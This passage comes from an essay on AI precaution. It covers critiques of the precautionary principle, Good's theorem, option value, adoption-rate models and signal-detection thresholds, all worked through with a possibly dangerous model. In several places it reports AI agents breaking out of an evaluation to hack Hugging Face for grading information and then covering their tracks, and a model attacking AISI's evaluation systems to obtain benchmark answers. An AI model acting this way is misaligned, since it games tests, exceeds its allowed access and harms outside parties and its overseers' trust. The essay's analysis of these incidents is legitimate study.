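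This argument is stronger than the one Alexander attacks, but it still relies on forecasts. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm and to prolong American dominance, and he expects cooperation to fail. Yet he says no one can make medium-term forecasts about a radical technology. He also assumes that the only choices are joining in and standing still. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, a blog post, agrees with him about the coming upheaval but rejects that choice and argues for working on control of the technology as it develops. It adds that the people who correctly predicted recent progress in AI are largely the same people who now worry about controlling it. A company that delays a model for two months to test it isn't standing still, and Cowen's post doesn't show that such a delay would be a mistake.

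### Precautions carry risks too

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published in 2003, two decades before the dispute about AI, objects more generally that the strong principle gives no guidance. In the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, might cause harm, so the principle forbids them all. A company that withholds the suspect model keeps it from vaccine researchers as well as from novices who might misuse it. A regulator who followed the Wingspread statement to the letter would have to demand proof that withholding the model is safe, which no one could provide.

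Sunstein thinks so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so they notice a new technology's possible harms and overlook its possible benefits. They trust nature too much, and they neglect the side effects of regulation. They also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. With AI, that last habit may well work against precaution, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues worry about this tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem.

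Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, and that it makes sense to spend heavily against a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism. He objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle because it weighs only one side. His objection does not apply to the weak Rio version, since that version requires measures to be cost-effective.

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how hard it can be to tell which option is more cautious. A lake is dying, and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

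| | Iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, measures how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. That maximum is 5 points for adding the iron and 7 for doing nothing, so under this rule the right choice is to add the iron. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly cautious answer here, while defenders of minimax regret prefer their rule because it counts forgone benefits. Neither rule needs probabilities, and both count as precautionary.

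The philosopher Neil Manson made a sharper objection in 2002 to what he called the catastrophe principle, which says that people should take measures against any activity that could possibly lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes that belief. Similarly, if somebody wants to ban fossil fuels because they might end civilisation, a critic can reply that the ban might cause economic collapse, then nuclear war, then extinction. Requiring that the precaution not itself risk catastrophe won't help, because if bare possibility is enough, every precaution risks catastrophe.

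Gardiner's solution is to require that the threat be realistic. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the principle that applies only where there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from the activity to the catastrophe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with known cases or a good fit with existing knowledge, even if it is very improbable. Reasonable measures have to be effective, proportionate and consistent with one another.

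Daniel Steel adds that people must judge a precaution by the same standard of evidence and harm they use to condemn an activity. If the precaution fails that standard, they can't recommend it. If several precautions pass, they should choose the one with the least harmful side effects.

This answers Manson and also separates precautions that people often treat alike. One example is a filter that blocks detailed questions about dangerous viruses. A plausible mechanism leads from the unfiltered model to an attack, since the model does well at laboratory troubleshooting, but it is hard to think of one that leads from the filter to anything comparable, so the filter passes. A permanent worldwide halt to AI is much more doubtful, because somebody like Aaronson can argue that AI might prevent other catastrophes, and that argument is about as well supported as some of the arguments for the danger.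 Lowering the standard of plausibility to admit more speculative dangers from AI also admits more speculative dangers from the halt. Sunstein's and Manson's objections therefore raise serious problems for sweeping precautions but largely spare specific ones that sacrifice little.

### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne offer a stranger example of a precaution that does harm. In *AI Safety*, they assume for the sake of argument that AI threatens human existence, and they ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills her.

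The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do things they expect to make the outcome worse.

A safeguard on an AI system may give its developer the confidence to build a stronger system. By this argument, people should not take such safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

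The obvious reply is to deny the first premise. Let *p* be the chance of a serious late failure with the safety measure in place, and suppose that a small early failure is certain without it. The measure then does more harm than good only if *p* times the damage from the late failure is greater than the damage from the early one. If the late failure would be 20 times as bad, the measure is worth having as long as it brings *p* below one in 20. That may be a lot to ask, and Cappelen and colleagues think it is. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limit how reliable it can become. It also becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting the innermost part of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the whole bullseye. They argue that using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because even if safety usually kept pace with danger, a brief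 lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse.

Someone can instead accept that the climber will fall and put a net under her, or argue that a bad fall would teach her something or that the climb is worth the fall. The philosophers think these replies face the same difficulties. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they reject.

The argument's practical conclusion is less favourable to AI developers than it first appears. The third premise applies to safeguards that allow development to continue, such as a filter that lets a company sell a model it would otherwise hold back, but not to stopping development. If the premises hold, stopping the development of more powerful systems would also limit the severity of an eventual disaster, and would do so more surely than withholding safeguards. The argument may therefore support severe restrictions even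 if it counts against mild ones.

### Innovation by default

Other sceptics think precaution is the wrong default for regulators. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends what he calls *permissionless innovation*, in which people are free by default to try new technologies and governments deal with problems if they appear. He argues that a society that bases policy on its worst fears will never see the best outcomes. Thierer allows some precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

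The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, applied a similar view to AI in a February 2019 report by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. They contrast the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. They count a policy as precautionary if it treats AI as too dangerous to allow, too dangerous until someone proves it safe, or too dangerous without strict regulation. They list ten drawbacks of such policies, including slower and more expensive development, less adoption, higher prices, weaker growth, and losing ground to China in competitiveness and national security.

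The ten costs overlap. If regulation makes AI more expensive to develop, then higher prices, less adoption and fewer options for consumers mostly follow from that, and adding them all up would count the same loss several times. But the loss can be large, and it falls on people who will never know what they missed. ITIF is right that a regulator who looks only at accidents will overlook a patient whose disease would have had a treatment two years earlier without the regulation. How much weight such losses should get has to be calculated later.

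The best reply is that the general record of innovation is a much weaker guide to a model that has just outperformed virologists at troubleshooting their own experiments, because that result sets the model apart from most innovations. Most innovations may pose modest risks, which is a good reason to let developers go ahead with a new scheduling assistant or translation tool. Dealing with problems as they appear also assumes that somebody can still fix them afterwards. Thierer concedes this by making an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm, but he also requires the harm to be tangible and immediate, and people disagree about whether an untested capability meets those two conditions.

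Castro and McLaughlin's recommendations include pilot programmes, accountability for algorithms, and equal performance standards for AI and humans. A pilot programme investigates a product while temporarily restricting it to a limited group of users. Some defenders of innovation therefore want much the same thing as the milder advocates of precaution, and disagree mainly about who has to make the case for going further.

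### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position noticeably since 2024 but still object to restriction. In April 2025 they set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and argued that people could keep control of it without drastic policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacked six of their claims, including the claim that methods for controlling AI would be enough even if its goals were wrong. It also objected to dismissing some dangers as "speculative" and leaving less immediate ones for later.

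Then AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began breaking into other people's computers. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan list what they had got wrong. They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing rather than public use. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in a single field such as hacking.

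They now support making companies liable for what their agents do, investing in ways to control agents, and setting standards for how AI companies run themselves. They say nobody can yet be certain that AI will give hackers a lasting advantage over defenders, but that there is enough evidence to warrant urgent action. In 2024 they had rejected costly policies on extinction risk because nobody could justify the probability estimates. The two positions are compatible, since hacking by agents is a specific danger that people have already observed, and most of the measures they propose would cost far less than halting AI. Still, they want governments to act before the evidence is complete, as governments should under moderate versions of the precautionary principle.

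The critics at the AI Futures Project can take some encouragement from this. A danger that Kapoor and Narayanan had underestimated in 2025 had become urgent by late 2026, which is awkward for a policy of leaving less immediate risks until later. But Kapoor and Narayanan also claim support for their view that AI's dangers appear gradually, because the agents misbehaved and covered their tracks badly while they were still far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely.

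In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour an alternative to restricting AI. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome such limits, among whom they count many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They are testing whether AI can take over AI research, a prospect that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in the first tests, which the three plan to repeat as models improve.

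They see alignment as one defence among many, and *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected. Because they expect powerful models to remain widely available, they have less confidence in keeping such models from people who would misuse them. On this view, a government worried about the novice with the suspect model would fund detecting outbreaks and making vaccines, and one worried about hacking agents would help hospitals and power companies repair their software. Interest in resilience has grown quickly. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it.

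Many resilience measures pass the test that Narayanan and Kapoor set in a 2024 essay, because vaccines and secure software are worth having even if AI never helps an attacker. A reader of the essay asked whether policies should also have to work if the risk turns out to be high. By that standard, resilience does well against hacking and fairly well against a natural or engineered epidemic, provided the defences are ready before the attack. It offers little against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover, so Kapoor and colleagues can justify making it central only if they are right that such an outcome is too speculative to govern policy.

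## The case for investigating before deciding

People can try to find out, at least in part, whether AI could cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. Supporters of the third position want to do that before they choose. Decision theorists measure the benefit of such learning by its *value of information*, the expected loss that people avoid by learning something before they decide. An investigation is worthwhile when this value outweighs the money, time and risk it involves.

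### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Someone betting on a horse can estimate its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Both estimates are correct relative to their evidence on the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 by proving that a rational person never lowers their expected utility by making a free observation before choosing, and raises it unless the same act would be best whatever they saw. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes earlier work on the same idea, in an unpublished proof by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician.

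The proof compares two ways of choosing. Suppose a person is unsure which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and gets utility uᵢⱼ from act j if Hᵢ holds. An observation would have one of several results Eₖ. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, while someone who doesn't look has to pick one act for all of them. So

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

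The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing straight away. Ahmed and Salow compare this to income tax in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each American state as by imposing a single regime on the whole country.

The proof needs several assumptions:

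- The person has precise probabilities and utilities, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- They update by *conditionalization*, which means that on learning E they adopt as their new probability for H the one they previously gave to H on the supposition that E. They also know in advance that they will do this.
- The observation costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Making the observation does not affect any event on which the success of their acts depends.
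- They can tell exactly which result they got.

Ahmed and Salow question the last of these. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a viewer who can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she now thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, but 53 is odd. She is misled in the same way at every position. Suppose she is offered two bets, one on even and one on odd, that each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if they win. Without looking she would decline both, but if she looks she will always buy the losing one. Philosophers disagree about whether perception works like this. A capability evaluation usually ends in a score that everyone can read, so the problem is probably minor there.

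The need for precise probabilities matters more, because people who face an untested AI system often don't have them. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible rules for how such people should decide. They prefer rules that allow someone to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require it to be avoided. So under deep uncertainty, Good's theorem may not show that a company must run a free test, but their argument doesn't give the company a reason to refuse one.

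### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it without restrictions will cause a loss of 1,000 units. Restricting the model eliminates the danger but causes a loss of 50 units. Without a test, the expected loss from releasing the model without restrictions is 2% of 1,000, or 20 units. This is less than 50, so the company should not restrict it.

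Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 20 will be dangerous and 980 safe. The test will give these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |

About 14% of the flagged models are dangerous, so allowing one has an expected loss of about 140, while restricting it has a loss of only 50. Only 0.45% of the models that pass are dangerous, so allowing one of those has an expected loss of about 4.5. The company should therefore restrict a model that the test flags and allow one that passes. Over all 1,000 models, the expected loss is 114 × 50 from restrictions plus 4 × 1,000 from dangerous models that pass, which comes to 9,700, or 9.7 per model. The test cuts the expected loss per model from 20 to 9.7, so it is worth 10.3 per model, even though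 98 of the 114 flags are false alarms.

A weaker test might catch 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. It would flag 6 dangerous models and 196 safe ones, so a flagged model would have only a 3% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss would be about 30 from allowing a flagged model and 50 from restricting it. The company should therefore allow the model whatever the result, which makes the test worthless for this decision even though it provides some information about the danger.

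| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Restrict without testing | 50 |
| Allow without testing | 20 |
| Restrict if the weaker test flags the model | 24.1 |
| Restrict if the better test flags the model | 9.7 |
| Restrict if a perfect test flags the model | 1 |

A company that restricted every model the weaker test flagged would do worse than one that never tested. The last row shows that even a perfect test would save only 19 units, so the company should spend no more than that on research.

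These values depend on the assumed 2% chance of danger. If the chance were 0.1%, even the better test would be worthless, because a flagged model would still have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it were 10%, the company would restrict the model without a test, at a loss of 50 units. The test would then be worth 21.5 units, mostly because it would prevent unnecessary restrictions on safe models. So people who want to investigate first can't entirely avoid disputes over whose probabilities to trust, but they can use rougher estimates than they would need to choose between allowing and restricting the model. Someone who can say only that the chance of danger is between 2% and 10% doesn't know which to choose, but does know that the better test is worth at least 10 units.

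Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with advice to make what you do depend on the answer to a question. This is a useful rule for anyone commissioning a study of an AI system. They should write down beforehand which results would lead them to restrict the system. If they can't think of a result that would change their plans, they shouldn't pay for the study.

### Keeping the option open

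The value of a test also depends on whether the company sells the model during the test. Suppose the test takes three months, and the expected harm and the loss from restriction both build up evenly over a year. If the company sells the model during the test and then acts on the result, its expected loss for the year is about 12.3. If it withholds the model during the test, the expected loss is about 19.8, only slightly less than the 20 it would face if it released the model and never tested it.

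Selling during the test works only if the company can withdraw the model afterwards, as it can when it runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw it, so a test after release comes too late to affect the decision and the expected loss stays at 20. Being able to withdraw the model is therefore worth about 7.7 units in this example. This is the *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that people can reverse when they know more.

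Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced this idea into environmental economics in 1974. They showed that when some choices are irreversible, a risk-neutral society that expects to learn more should favour decisions that leave it more flexibility. This looks like a rigorous defence of precaution, because expecting better evidence becomes a reason to take some protective measures now, though people often cite it as a reason to delay them.

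Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the argument holds only under certain conditions once damage builds up with use. In their model, a society consumes a good in two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. The harm depends on how much people consume in the second period and on the fraction δ of their first-period consumption that remains toxic. Research between the periods helps them estimate the severity x. They choose first-period consumption c₁ to maximise

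u(c₁) + E[ max E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) ],

where they choose c₂ after seeing the research. Gollier and colleagues then compared two societies with the same beliefs, one of which expects better research than the other, to see which should be more careful now.

Expecting better research has two opposing effects on how much caution is justified now. A society that expects to use the good more efficiently later also expects to be richer, so it has less reason to go without now. But it will also consume more whenever the research is reassuring, which makes its future more variable, and a prudent society prepares for that by holding back. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when future income is uncertain, by P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible severities, the prospect of better research justifies more caution now only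 if P is at least 2A.

That condition is demanding. For the standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, it requires γ to be below 1, and published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better research cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when people could reduce the toxic stock later, and to less than 2 when they could not. With γ at 2, it raised first-period consumption when people could reduce the stock, and could raise or lower it when they could not. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has a weak economic basis because of such competing effects.

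The older argument seems the better guide for the suspect model. Publishing a model is a single step that nobody can take back, so it is closer to the irreversible choices studied in 1974 than to the slow accumulation of a pollutant. But precautions can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad has pointed out that a society that builds pollution-control equipment and then learns that the damage is small can't instantly recover what it spent. A government that closes a research programme may find it just as hard to bring the staff back. Option value therefore favours a temporary restriction over both an irrevocable release and a permanent ban.

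### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who include learning in models of AI adoption disagree about whether learning should make adoption slower or faster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does more harm than good and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The probability of a disaster, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming.

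In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and speed up later. In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology can't go back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. A more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters less when growth will be high anyway. Private firms would adopt it too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

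Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and a damage d, which is greater than b, if AI turns out to be harmful. If it is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. They learn everything from full adoption and nothing from waiting. When they can reverse their choice, immediate full adoption is worthwhile if

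b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and δ is the weight they give to the second period. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. With learning, the planner should adopt it at any probability up to about 39%, and accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of finding out.

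Gans also worked out what happens when people can learn in a laboratory without any adoption, and when they cannot reverse adoption. This table shows how the chance to learn changes early adoption in each case, compared with a planner who expects to learn nothing.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
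| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm on the evidence so far.

The models differ on whether people have to use AI to learn about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted AI, mostly for simplicity, they say, and they accept that early adoption might help people learn. Gans assumes for his main result that learning requires adoption. Neither assumption can be right for every danger. A laboratory study of AI tutors might show that they weaken students' motivation for a few weeks, but not how schools and students adapt over several years, so Gans's assumption makes sense for those longer-term effects.

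Releasing a model to learn about its harms is much less attractive when the question is whether it helps novices make biological weapons. The company would learn the answer from an attack. It would learn little from a year without one, since few people attempt such attacks. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he describes as similar to harms from earlier information technology. A society can usually withstand the first of these harms and adjust, but it may not get that chance after an engineered epidemic.

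Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The firm knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator, but cares less about harm to society or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself. A firm that goes slower than the cap has presumably learned something that makes waiting worthwhile, and its caution also benefits society.

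When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only policy, among those with that guarantee, that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. The model allows for side effects that appear only after enough time has passed, so scaling up faster is no substitute for waiting. The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately knows or wants, but it depends on the regulator's own starting probability of danger, which the sceptics would dispute. Still, the result supports roughly what a cautious company might do anyway, which is to give the suspect AI model to a few vetted laboratories, watch what happens, and then admit more users.

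### When investigating does harm

Good's theorem applies only when gathering evidence has no drawbacks, and gathering most evidence about AI does have them, most obviously delay. In the worked example, withholding the model for a six-month test would bring the expected loss to about 30, one and a half times the expected loss from releasing it untested. If the company had to withhold the model during testing, it would do better with a less accurate test that took a few weeks.

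Research can also be dangerous in itself, as it was in 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services. The data known to have been taken, the answers to a benchmark on exploiting software, was fairly harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that a model under test had tried to break into the institute's evaluation systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark.

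These tests failed Good's condition that looking must not affect the events that matter. The people running them wanted to know whether a model could break into computers, and in OpenAI's case they found out when it broke into someone else's. They learned something valuable and the harm was fairly small, but they had not chosen how much harm to cause, and Hugging Face had not agreed to bear it. Even a small risk of this kind can cancel out a test's value. The better test in the worked example is worth 10.3 units, so a 1% chance that running it would cause the full loss of 1,000 would remove almost all of its value.

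Porcaro, a law professor, proposes that the law treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. American courts hold people who carry out such "ultrahazardous" activities liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the people using it could both have to pay for harm from testing or using it. Testers would then have a reason to consider outsiders' losses when deciding whether to run a test and how well to isolate it. Porcaro admits that courts might not accept this, because they have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm. Liability would also make testing more expensive, but since it would cover ordinary use too, a developer couldn't escape it by releasing the model untested.

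A test can do harm by reassuring people too much. Good's ideal reasoner takes into account that a model which passes the better test still has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. A real company might notice only that the model passed, and then sell it more widely, connect it to more systems and stop watching for problems. If these changes raise the loss from a missed danger from the original 1,000 units to more than about 3,600, the company would have been better off skipping the test and keeping its old habits. This threshold assumes that the test catches 80% of dangerous models, which is hard to establish.

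### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to investigate a danger that nobody could safely test. By 1942 Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion would make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse. Hackaday's *why nuclear bombs cant set the world on fire* (2023) describes the fear that this fusion would release enough energy to sustain itself until it had consumed the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one reaction, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

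The only direct experiment was the explosion itself, so Teller and Emil Konopinski did calculations instead. Their report with C. Marvin deals mainly with nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. A reaction could spread only if colliding nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even then, they found that the gas would always lose energy faster than it gained it. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs much larger than those under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

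They still could not rule out some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic contamination worldwide. They asked for further work because of the complexity of their argument and, in a phrase Häggström quotes, "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The officials who ordered the test may not have read those words first, because IFPAN, a Polish physics institute, dates the report to April 1946, nine months after the test in New Mexico. Hackaday says that Teller and Konopinski had reported their findings about six months before the test, so there was presumably an earlier version, though it may not have ended the same way. A Physics Forums user called undefined314 quotes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe said that Konopinski's work had "put the question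 really at rest".

The study was worth doing even though the test went ahead. If the calculation had shown that the reaction could produce more energy than it lost, the physicists would presumably have tried to stop the test. It is less clear that they should have waited for more research. Better measurements of nitrogen could hardly have changed the decision, because the physicists had already assumed a pessimistically high value and found that the reaction would still die out. Research into other ways for the air to burn might have changed it, and with everyone's life at stake, even a very small chance of finding one could have justified a delay.

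Häggström compares the episode to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released it. The comparison is partly fair, since in both cases people went ahead with questions still open. But the physicists could use known laws to calculate how bad the outcome might be under pessimistic assumptions. OpenAI had no comparable theory of what GPT-4 might do, so more research was more likely to change its answer. OpenAI could also continue that research after the release and withdraw the model if the results were bad, while the physicists could not have undone an explosion.

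## How unequal the costs of error must be

After an investigation, a company will usually still be unsure whether its model is dangerous, and it has to decide whether it has learned enough to justify a restriction. Advocates of precaution point out, often correctly, that missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Whether that justifies a restriction depends on how much worse it would be, how likely the danger is, and what the restriction is.

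### How much evidence is enough

Kaivanto works this out with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise when misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm. The strength of a test result is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The better test in the worked example flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. It passed 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so a pass has a ratio of about 0.22. A result with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to change one's mind.

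Let *p* be the probability of danger before the evidence comes in, and L the likelihood ratio of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger afterwards are L × p/(1 − p). Now let F be the extra cost of a false alarm, meaning how much more it costs to restrict a harmless model than to release it. Let M be the extra cost of a missed danger, meaning how much more it costs to release a dangerous model than to restrict it. Restricting has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger, multiplied by M, are greater than F. So the company should restrict the model when

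L > (1 − p)/p × F/M.

Doubling the harm from a missed danger lowers this threshold exactly as much as halving the loss from the restriction. If *p* is small, doubling the probability of danger has roughly the same effect. Two people can therefore agree on a restriction even if one thinks the danger is grave but unlikely and the other thinks it is milder but more likely.

A company whose only information is its starting estimate has an L of 1. It should restrict the model if M is more than (1 − p)/p times F. At a 10% chance of danger, a missed danger has to be more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm for a restriction to be justified. At 2% it has to be more than 49 times as bad, and at 0.1% more than 999 times.

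Most scientists use a fixed standard instead. They call a result significant if it would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect, whatever the consequences of a mistake. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a correction for the mismatch between that convention and the needs of policymakers, who have to weigh those consequences. On this view, regulators who worked directly from probabilities and consequences wouldn't need a separate principle. Many advocates of precaution would find that deflating, but it makes clear that they have to defend their estimates of both.

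### A filter and a withheld model

Suppose again that there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and that missing the danger would cost 1,000 units more than catching it, after subtracting whatever the precaution itself costs when the danger is real. The company is considering two precautions. If the model is harmless, a filter on virology questions would cost 5 units and withholding the model would cost 50. The threshold is 49 × 5/1,000, or 0.245, for the filter and 49 × 50/1,000, or 2.45, for withholding the model.

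Before any tests, L is 1, so the company should install the filter and should not withhold the model. Removing the filter would require evidence with a likelihood ratio below 0.245, and withholding the model would require a ratio above 2.45. A flag from the better test has a ratio of 8, which is easily enough to justify withholding. The weaker test flagged 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so its flag has a ratio of only 1.5, which is not enough. In both calculations, the danger is equally likely and equally bad, and missing it is much worse than a false alarm. Without test results, that asymmetry justifies the filter but is too small to justify withholding the model.

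The filter is worth having as long as it prevents about a quarter of the harm. If it prevented half, M would fall to 500 and the threshold would rise to 0.49, still below 1. Having the filter also weakens the case for doing more. If it prevents 90% of the harm, withholding the model as well would prevent only the remaining 100 units, at a further cost of about 45, and the threshold for that extra step is about 22. For this kind of reason, Kaivanto recommends estimating the costs of each combination of measures separately, then using ordinary cost-benefit analysis to choose among those that pass.

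The thresholds depend heavily on the starting probability and the benefits people would give up. This table adds a much longer halt, which would mean a loss of 500 units if the model is harmless. A company can justify any measure whose threshold is below 1 before it has run a test.

| Chance of danger before testing | Filter (5) | Withholding the model (50) | Long halt (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 50 | 500 |
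| 2% | 0.245 | 2.45 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

At 0.1%, even the filter needs some evidence behind it. At 30%, the halt still needs a little.

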